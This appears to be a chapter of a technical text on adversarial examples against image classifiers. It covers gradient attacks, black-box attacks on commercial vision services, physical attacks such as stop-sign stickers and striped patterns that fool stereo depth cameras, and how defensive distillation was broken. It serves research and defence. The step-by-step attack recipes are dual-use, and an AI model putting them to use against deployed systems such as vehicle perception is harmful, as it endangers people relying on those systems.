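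The team could at least rule out random quirks of single networks. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. This ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples computed against the whole group, and still misclassified 87.9% of those computed against just one member.

### From one step to many

FGSM measures the slopes once, at the original image, and assumes that they hold all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each one. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate, but the name has stuck.) With step size $\alpha$ it goes as follows:

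1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Any value now more than $\epsilon$ from the original returns to the limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 returns to the nearer end.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
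5. Repeat the whole procedure from other random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

Steps 2 and 3 together make the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\Pi$ replaces an image with the nearest one that the budget allows. Suppose a pixel value is 100 in the original file, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The value may then lie anywhere from 92 to 108. If it stands at 107 and the next step takes it to 109, projection puts it back to 108. For an $L_2$ budget, projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is $\epsilon$.

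Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses 20 steps of $\epsilon/4$ from each of three random starts, which are fairly typical settings. Eight steps can move a value from one end of its permitted range to the other, so the attack has time to reverse a mistaken change.

If the loss were linear, no slope would change sign, and PGD would end at exactly the perturbation that FGSM finds in one step. Any advantage of PGD over FGSM is therefore a sign of curvature. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found a good deal of curvature. Some of their successful perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so the linear approximation would have predicted a *fall* in the loss. Larger perturbations also matched the original gradient less well. PGD could still fool networks that had learned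 to resist FGSM. The linear approximation is thus good enough to find errors in ordinary networks, but it doesn't fully describe the loss within the perturbation budget.

The same experiments also supported using PGD as a test. A search for the maximum of a function with many peaks can get stuck on a low one, so Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out a rare, much higher peak. The conjecture also assumes that the gradients are informative, which was not true of some later defences. The team also used PGD during training, and it became the field's standard attack.

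### Is linearity enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016) reject the linear explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They agree that an aligned change shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, but point out that the score can also grow with $n$. If both grow at the same rate, more inputs do not bring the image closer to the boundary.

They checked this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, filling in the new pixels by interpolation and adding a little noise. A linear classifier (a support vector machine, or SVM) misclassified 2.7% of the digits at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took an $L_2$ perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. Spread evenly, both perturbations change each pixel by about 0.16, so the classifier was no easier to fool with 51 times as many pixels.

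This seems a fair answer to the claim that high dimension by itself makes a classifier vulnerable, but the comparison with random noise still holds. An aligned change has $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of a random one of the same size, which explains why noise is harmless to a classifier that a small aligned change can fool. The factor does not determine how small that aligned change is compared with the image.

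Their second objection is a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Every image in their toy problem is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learns to ignore the left half and weigh all the pixels in the right half equally. Although this classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, no small change can fool it. The most efficient attack turns a black right half grey and finally white, which produces a genuine member of the other class.

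Tanay and Griffin think adversarial examples depend on the angle at which the boundary meets the data. In a simplified picture, the images are dots on a sheet of paper, with one class on the left and the other on the right, and the boundary is a flat board standing upright along the line between them. If the board tilts around that line until it almost lies against the paper, it still divides the dots in the same way, so its accuracy doesn't change, but every dot is now close to the board. A small move off the paper can then take a dot across it. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the directions of low variance correspond to moves off the paper.

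They measure the tilt from the boundary halfway between the average images of the two classes. If a class average lies at distance 1 from that boundary, tilting by an angle $\theta$ reduces the distance to $\cos\theta$. In one of their calculations, the data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of images, so accuracy on a test set would barely change. But if the tilt is directly away from the halfway boundary, the distance to the class average falls from 0.99 to 0.16, and an attacker starting from that average would need a change only about one sixth as large.

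Tanay and Griffin attribute this tilt to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the images in the toy problem with pure noise, so that no simple rule could separate the classes perfectly. An SVM with a suitable penalty on large weights misclassified some training images and tilted by only 3 degrees. Without the penalty, the SVM fitted every training image, including the noise, by using directions of low variance, and it tilted by 87 degrees. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations, similar to those that fool GoogLeNet, could then fool it. On the MNIST 3s and 7s, loosening the penalty raised the tilt from 4 degrees to 83.

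These experiments make a good case that boundary tilting explains adversarial examples in linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that extending this explanation to deep networks is a hypothesis, and it has trouble explaining transfer. Networks trained on separate halves of MNIST share some adversarial examples, although each should overfit to its own half. One could reply that both halves have the same directions of low variance, so the boundaries might tilt in similar ways. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples works by removing the tilt.

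### Networks that have learned nothing

In the enlarged digits, the score grew in proportion to the number of pixels because training had aligned the weights with the difference between a 3 and a 7. A linear classifier with random weights has no such alignment, so the terms of its score $w \cdot x$ have random signs and mostly cancel, and the score's size is only about $\|w\|\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$. A step of length $r$ along $w$ changes the score by $r\|w\|$. The attacker can therefore reverse the score's sign with a step of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$, which for an ImageNet picture is 1/388 of the image's length $\|x\|$. Several theorems extend this calculation to neural networks with random weights that return a single number, whose sign is the label.

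The first came from Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth with normally distributed random weights, where each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any given input, following the gradient for a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the label with probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows. This happens because the output starts small and, as they prove, the gradient stays large throughout the neighbourhood, so the output soon crosses zero.

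Shrinking layers are a severe restriction. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) allowed a wide hidden layer, but only studied networks with one hidden layer. For ReLU units, that layer must be somewhat wider than the input, but not exponentially wide. They scale the input to have length $\sqrt{n}$. The output and the length of the gradient are then both around 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{n}$. The network is therefore practically linear over that range, and one gradient step of constant length reverses the label. In simulations with more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, the step worked on every sample. Bubeck's team regard their theorems as confirming the linear hypothesis.

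*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided the narrowest layer is not extremely narrow compared with the widest. The distance is again of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$, with a constant that grows with depth. The result can fail if the depth grows as a power of $n$, because a random network can then return almost the same number for every input, leaving no label to reverse. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the remaining condition on width.

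Image classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth have an adversarial example near the input, but does not give a way to find it. The guaranteed distance is at most about $\|x\|/\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the number of input channels (the values stored at each position), and it is shorter for typical inputs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduces the distance to $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the total number of input values, for inputs in which most values are not close to zero. It also proves that a single gradient step succeeds with probability at least 95%. These results require a fixed depth, a number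 of channels that does not grow much from layer to layer, and smooth units, which excludes ReLU.

Both convolutional theorems also require the number of input channels to be large compared with the logarithm of the image size. A colour photograph has three channels and tens of thousands of positions, so neither theorem strictly covers a network that reads raw photographs. This requirement may be a limit of the proofs rather than of the phenomenon, but the theorems give no guarantee for GoogLeNet.

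The theorems show that a network can have this weakness without overfitting, mislabelled data or any training. They differ from theorems about data distributions, which apply to every possible classifier for certain kinds of data. Daniely and Schacham stress that their result holds even for tasks where some other classifier, such as a person, is robust.

Drawing conclusions about trained networks is much harder. A theorem about "most" weights may not cover the weights that training produces, because these are a tiny and very unusual fraction. The proofs also depend on a score close to zero, and training pushes the scores of training images away from zero. Finally, a random network has no right answers, so an adversarial example for it is just an input whose arbitrary label changes easily.

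There is some evidence that the distances are similar in trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with each image scaled to length 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$ is 1. For most of the 1,000 digits they tried, they found an adversarial example within a few units. This distance is roughly the size the theorem predicts, but it does not show that the cause is the same. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear as random ones do. Other researchers have proved that adversarial examples exist in some trained two-layer networks.

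The random-weight account does not explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. The gradients of two independent random networks are almost perpendicular, so a perturbation computed against one acts on the other like a random change, about $\sqrt{n}$ times less effective than the worst-case perturbation for that second network. Adversarial examples for trained networks do transfer, so whatever their perturbations have in common must come from the training or the data.

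## Attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect, and on physical objects

FGSM and PGD need the model's weights. A company that sells image classification over the internet normally keeps the weights private and returns only a label or a few scores for each picture. Because adversarial examples transfer, an attacker could compute them on another model and submit them to the company's. But training that model takes tens of thousands of labelled images of the right kind, which an outsider may not have.

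### Letting the target label the training data

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the target itself as the source of labels. Their attacker knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data, and sees only the winning label for each image submitted. The attack trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the target whose weights the attacker does know:

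1. Collect a few images of the right general kind, such as ten of each digit.
2. Submit them to the target and record the labels it returns.
3. Train the surrogate on these labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel a small step along the sign of the surrogate's gradient, and add the new images to the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then run FGSM on the surrogate and submit the results to the target.

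If $F$ is the surrogate and $O(x)$ is the label that the target gives to image $x$, step 4 enlarges the set $S_k$ to

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \{\, x + \lambda \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F(x)_{O(x)}) : x \in S_k \,\}.$$

The new images lie in directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help locate its decision boundaries. The team also tried querying the target with random noise, but surrogates trained that way failed to learn. Each round doubles the set of images, so an attacker who starts with 100 has used 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

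The first target was MetaMind, an online service that trained networks automatically. The team uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later could query, but not inspect, a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. A surrogate evidently does not have to be accurate to be useful to an attacker. One that started from 150 MNIST test digits reached an accuracy of only 81.20%, yet MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples computed on it. Another, which started from 100 digits that the team had drawn on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67.00%, but the classifier still mislabelled 78.72% of its adversarial examples.

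The attack also does not need the target's architecture, although knowing it helps. In a test against a network that the team had trained locally, examples from a surrogate with the same architecture fooled the target 75.74% of the time. Surrogates with eight other architectures had success rates from 43.48% to 65.95%.

Papernot's team next attacked digit classifiers that Amazon's and Google's machine learning services had trained for them. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that each classifier mislabelled. Without an attack, both classifiers mislabelled about 8% of images.

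| Queries | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000 | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

For the row with 2,000 queries, the team stopped the doubling after three rounds and added only 400 new images in each later round. They also reversed the step's direction from time to time. Amazon later disclosed in its documentation that its service used logistic regression, which probably explains why a logistic regression surrogate did so well after 800 queries.

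The services were real, but the task was easy and the $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 was large. On photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign, again with a locally trained target, between 64.24% and 69.03% of the examples transferred. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) objected in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that nobody had yet shown that this way of training a surrogate works on varied images such as those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

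### Transfer between different kinds of model

Amazon's logistic regression model was vulnerable to adversarial examples made using a neural network, so the two kinds of model must share some weaknesses. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tested this systematically on MNIST with neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours.

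Two of the five models have no gradient. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels, and the results lead to a labelled leaf. To attack it, the team looked for a nearby leaf with a different label and changed only the pixels that determine the path to it. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The team replaced this abrupt choice with a smooth weighted average over the training images and applied FGSM to that.

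They first trained five models with each method, using a separate set of 10,000 digits for each model. More than 94% of the examples computed on one logistic regression model fooled another. Between neural networks, the figure was at least 49%. Support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were less vulnerable to examples computed on models of the same type.

They then trained one model per method on all 50,000 digits and tried each model's adversarial examples on the others. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples computed on logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Depending on where the examples came from, the tree's error rate ranged from 47.20% to 89.29%, and the neural network's from 0.82% to 38.27%. A majority vote of all five models still misclassified 44.14% of the logistic regression examples.

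The weakness therefore extends beyond deep networks and linear classifiers to decision trees and nearest neighbours. In this experiment, the deep network was the hardest model to fool. The comparison between methods is rough because the perturbations computed on the tree were only about a tenth as large as the others, measured by the sum of all pixel changes. Their smaller size alone could explain some of the low figures. The experiment covers only digits, and the examples made by FGSM used a budget of 0.25.

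Transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a study of large image models in which untargeted examples that transfer were easy to find, but targeted ones rarely produced the chosen label on a second model.

### One perturbation for most images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single perturbations that each change a network's label for most photographs. An attacker who has one can add it to any picture without further computation or queries to the target.

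The algorithm starts with a zero perturbation $v$ and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If $v$ already changes the network's label for an image, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would push the image, with $v$ added, across the decision boundary, adds that change to $v$, and projects the result back into the budget. It repeats this over the whole set until $v$ changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

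Moosavi-Dezfooli's team used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to compute perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, two and a half times the limit now usual for ImageNet. They tested each perturbation on 50,000 other photographs, using the network it was computed on and five others.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on the other five |
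|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

These figures count every changed label, even when the original label was wrong, so they are not quite error rates. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on every network tested. Another, computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

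A network has many such perturbations. Shuffling the training images produced five for GoogLeNet that were nearly perpendicular to one another. Most of the altered photographs received one of a few dominant labels, although the algorithm does not target any particular label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. They also trained VGG-F further on images with universal perturbations added, but a newly computed perturbation still changed the network's label for 76.2% of images.

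### Attacks that only ask questions

An attacker can also search for an adversarial example without a surrogate by querying the target directly. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient from them. One way is to change each input value in turn and measure how the probability changes, but a 224 by 224 color photograph has 150,528 values, so a single gradient would take that many queries.

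Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values at once in random directions. For each random direction $u_i$ they submit two images, one shifted a little along $u_i$ and one shifted the opposite way. If the first gets a higher probability for the wanted label $l$, the gradient points partly along $u_i$. Averaging over $n$ directions gives the estimate

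$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ P(l \mid x + \sigma u_i) - P(l \mid x - \sigma u_i) \right] u_i,$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the shift. The estimate is noisy, but it is good enough for PGD to use in place of the true gradient.

This stops working if the target returns only its top label and that label's score, because the wanted label will not be on top at the start. Ilyas's team therefore begins with a picture of the wanted class and gradually blends in the original photograph, keeping the wanted label on top. If the target returns no scores, they add slight noise to copies of the image and use the share that still receive the wanted label in place of that label's probability. Each estimate takes many queries.

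The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues also needs only labels. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, which can be pure noise, and moves towards the original photograph along the boundary between right and wrong labels. At each step it makes a random sideways move at a constant distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step closer. It shortens the sideways moves if far fewer than half of them leave the label wrong, and lengthens them if half or more do.

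On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack ended with perturbations about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but it took about 1.2 million queries per image. Most of the reduction in perturbation size came much earlier. In one targeted example, the picture was plainly a cat after about 10,000 queries, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian. The attack also fooled Clarifai's commercial brand and celebrity recognition models, using only the names they returned. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

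*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) makes better use of the labels. It finds the boundary by binary search between a wrongly labelled image and the original. There it submits a batch of slightly perturbed copies and uses their labels to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong region. It steps in that direction, then searches for the boundary again. On CIFAR-10, it got roughly 70% of its adversarial examples within $8/255$ of the original with 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to do the same.

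Some attacks that use scores never estimate a gradient. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, pick a direction at random from a fixed set, and add it to the image or subtract it. Their program has fewer than 20 lines. The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, is similarly simple:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour value up or down by the full budget at random.
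2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each of the three colours, move all its values to the upper or the lower limit of the budget.
3. Keep the change if it reduces the lead of the correct label over its closest rival. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with squares that become smaller according to a fixed schedule, and stop when the label changes.

On ResNet-50 the attack needed 73 queries on average when it changed squares of pixels, but 339 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered over the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that a convolutional network's filters each look at a small square patch, and a square change covers more whole patches than any other shape of the same area. On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the photographs.

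The next table compares query counts for attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, or nearly 13 of the 255 steps.

| Attack | What the target reveals | Goal | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong label | 197 (average) | 99.7% |
| Gradient estimates | All scores | A chosen label | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
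| Gradient estimates | Top label and its score | A chosen label | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| Gradient estimates | Top label only | A chosen label | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |

Hiding the scores made the targeted attack need more than 200 times as many queries, although later results in *HopSkipJumpAttack* suggest that many of the extra queries were avoidable. The gap between 197 and 11,550 queries is partly due to the harder goal of a targeted attack. Another attack based on gradient estimates needed 957 queries on average when any wrong label would do. An attacker who uses a surrogate queries the target only while training the surrogate, and then needs no more queries for any number of images.

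Ilyas and colleagues reported that Clarifai at the time charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after an initial allowance, so 11,550 queries would have cost less than $30 and 2.7 million about $6,500. The team also carried out a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns scores for only a few labels. According to *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019), that attack took about 20,000 queries for one image, with changes of up to a tenth of the pixel range.

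Models that accept both images and text share the weakness.

### Printed photographs

These attackers all give the model a file and control every pixel in it. When the model gets its input from a camera, the attacker controls only the object being photographed. Printing a perturbation shifts its colours, the light and viewing angle vary, and the camera adds blur and noise. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel values might no longer fool the model after these changes.

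In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) computed adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs with full access to Inception v3, using budgets of up to 16 of the 255 steps. They printed these next to the originals on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, cropped the pictures automatically and ran them through the network. They held the phone roughly straight in front of the page in normal indoor light, but did not precisely control the angle, distance or lighting.

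Kurakin and colleagues measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the network labels correctly after they are printed and photographed. If 80 altered images fool the network as files and it labels 20 of those correctly as photographs, the destruction rate is 25%. They report that a large fraction of the examples still fooled the network when photographed, even though the attack did not account for printing.

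The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that FGSM examples survived printing and photography especially well. This makes sense because attacks with many small steps find finer perturbations, which are more effective in a digital file but presumably easier for a camera to disturb. Kurakin's team also fooled a phone app with a printed picture of a washing machine, without using the app's model to compute the perturbation, but they did not measure how often this attack works.

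### A turtle that looks like a rifle

A flat print photographed from the front is an easy case. Other researchers soon found that standard adversarial examples often stop working when the viewpoint changes, and some concluded that real systems might not be at risk. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by building the changes of viewpoint into the attack. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one altered object that works on average over a whole range of conditions:

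$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \left[ \log P(l \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, \| \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \|_2 \right].$$

$x$ is the original colour pattern on the object's surface, $x'$ is the altered pattern and $l$ is the label the attacker wants. Each transformation $t$ turns a pattern into a picture of the object in a particular pose and light, and $T$ is the distribution from which the attack samples $t$. The second term penalises visible differences, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive.

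At each step the program computes the gradient for each of 40 random views and moves the pattern along the average. For a fixed pose, every pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of points in the pattern, plus a constant, so the program can easily compute the gradient with respect to the pattern. For objects they meant to print, the team also randomly varied the camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

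In simulation, the team made 200 altered objects from ten shapes, each meant to receive a randomly chosen wrong label. Inception v3 gave that label in 83.4% of random views on average and the correct one in 1.1%. The team then had an altered turtle and an altered baseball 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

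This is strong evidence that a changing viewpoint does not by itself protect a classifier, at least from an attacker who has the weights, as this team did. A pattern that must work under more conditions generally has to differ more from the original. The average colour difference per pixel was about 100 times as large for the simulated objects as for flat images that the team had made robust to rotation, scaling and noise.

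### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) tested an attack on a real stop sign. The attack also allows for different physical conditions, but it changes the sign only with black and white stickers. The classifier labeled the stop sign as a speed limit sign, as the attackers intended, in all the images taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames captured from a moving vehicle.

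The attack targeted a road-sign classifier, which decides only what kind of sign a picture shows. A car also needs a detector, which finds signs in a whole scene from changing distances. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested the standard detectors of the time on data shared by the sticker team and found that they still recognised the stickered signs. The two results are compatible because the stickers were not designed to fool a detector. But the 84.8% is not an estimate of how often a self-driving car would miss the sign.

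Unlike the faint perturbations of the earlier chapters, the stickers are visible to anyone. A driver would probably take them for vandalism and still stop, so the sign's true label has not changed, and in this sense it is an adversarial example. But the attack changes a small area by a large amount, so a model that resists changes of $8/255$ to every pixel may not resist it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) points out that people can notice changes to an object and that the attacker has to alter every object separately. It proposes putting a sticker with faint dots on the camera instead, which affects everything the camera sees, much like a universal perturbation.

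### Driving systems and false distances

Some more recent attacks on driving systems leave the label alone and change the apparent distance of an object. Many robots and some cars measure distance with a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software matches each point in the left picture with the same point in the right one and measures how far it has shifted. If the shift is $d$ pixels, the distance is

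$$Z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the gap between the two lenses. A larger shift means a closer object, so a wrong match produces a wrong distance.

*DoubleStar* (2021) exploits this with two bright lights. Because the lights look alike, the software pairs one in the left picture with the other in the right picture and reports a nonexistent obstacle close to the camera. *DepthVanish* (2025) uses optimisation to design printed patches against stereo systems, and notes that earlier work on these systems was mostly digital and white-box.

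*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) uses simple repeating patterns, such as stripes, and needs no optimisation. Suppose that $fB$ is 84, so a car 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels, and that the car carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. Each stripe in the left picture then matches several stripes in the right one equally well. If the software picks the next stripe on one side, the shift becomes 12.4 pixels and the car seems to be 6.8 metres away. If it picks the next stripe on the other side, the shift becomes 4.4 pixels and the car seems to be 19 metres away. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration. An attacker who understands these can control the false distance quite finely.

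The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, making part of the car seem too close. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h.

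The attack worked on three deep learning models for estimating depth and on two conventional matching algorithms that involve no learning, so it is weaker evidence about learned models than the turtle is, although it may matter more for road safety. The pattern is in plain view, and there is no limit on how much it may change the image. The fault can occur without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects produce the same ambiguity. Existing defences did not stop the attack, so the team proposes comparing the similarity scores of the candidate matches and suppressing distances based on ambiguous matches.

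## How published defences were broken

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed one of the first defences that seemed to work. It leaves the network's design alone and changes only the training, using a softmax with an extra number $T$, the temperature:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}.$$

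At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. If three classes have logits of 10, 5 and 0, their probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0% at a temperature of 1, but 51%, 31% and 19% at a temperature of 10. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images and record the probabilities it returns.
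3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The probabilities contain more information than a plain label. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot's team expected training on these probabilities to stop the network from fitting its training images too tightly, and so make its output smoother around each image.

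Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with an attack that changes a few input values by a large amount, at most 112 per image. For each of 100 images, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong classes. At a distillation temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took the small gradients to mean that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

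Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of the loss vanishes because of rounding. During training, the softmax divides every logit by $T$, so the network learns to make its logits about $T$ times larger to compensate. With $T = 100$, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. The division is removed after training, but the logits stay large. If the correct class led by 5 after the division, it now leads by 500, and the runner-up's probability is about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds both this probability and the gradient to zero.

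The adversarial examples still existed. An attacker can recover a usable gradient by dividing all the logits by 100, which leaves every label the same because the largest logit is still the largest. With this change, the L-BFGS attack of 2013 worked again, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

They also designed a new attack that avoids the softmax altogether. Like the 2013 attack, it looks for a short perturbation that produces a chosen label $t$, but it replaces cross-entropy with the gap between logits:

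$$f(x') = \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; -\kappa \right).$$

If the target class has a logit of 3 and the highest other class has 8, then $f$ is 5. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ falls to zero when the two logits are equal and stays there if the target's lead grows, so enlarging the perturbation further doesn't reduce $f$. A positive $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target's logit leads by $\kappa$, so the classifier makes the error with more confidence.

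The second change concerns the requirement that every pixel value stay between 0 and 1. Clipping the values after each step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the loss creates flat spots where the search can get stuck. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each altered value as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 whatever $w_i$ is, and searched over $w$ without any limits:

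$$\min_{w} \; \left\| \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1) - x \right\|_2^2 + c \, f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)\right).$$

The constant $c$ now multiplies the loss term, whereas in the 2013 attack it multiplied the perturbation's length. A binary search finds roughly the smallest $c$ that succeeds, because a larger $c$ makes the first steps move so quickly towards the target that the perturbation ends up longer than necessary. With a randomly chosen target on MNIST, using the logit gap as the loss gave perturbations about a fifth shorter than using cross-entropy.

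The attack described so far is the $L_2$ version. For $L_0$, the attack runs the $L_2$ version repeatedly, freezing the pixel that contributes least after each run, until that version fails. For $L_\infty$, it penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold. All three versions succeeded on every image, with and without distillation. The table gives the average perturbation each version needed for a random target.

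| Dataset | Norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $L_0$ | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST | $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_0$ | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

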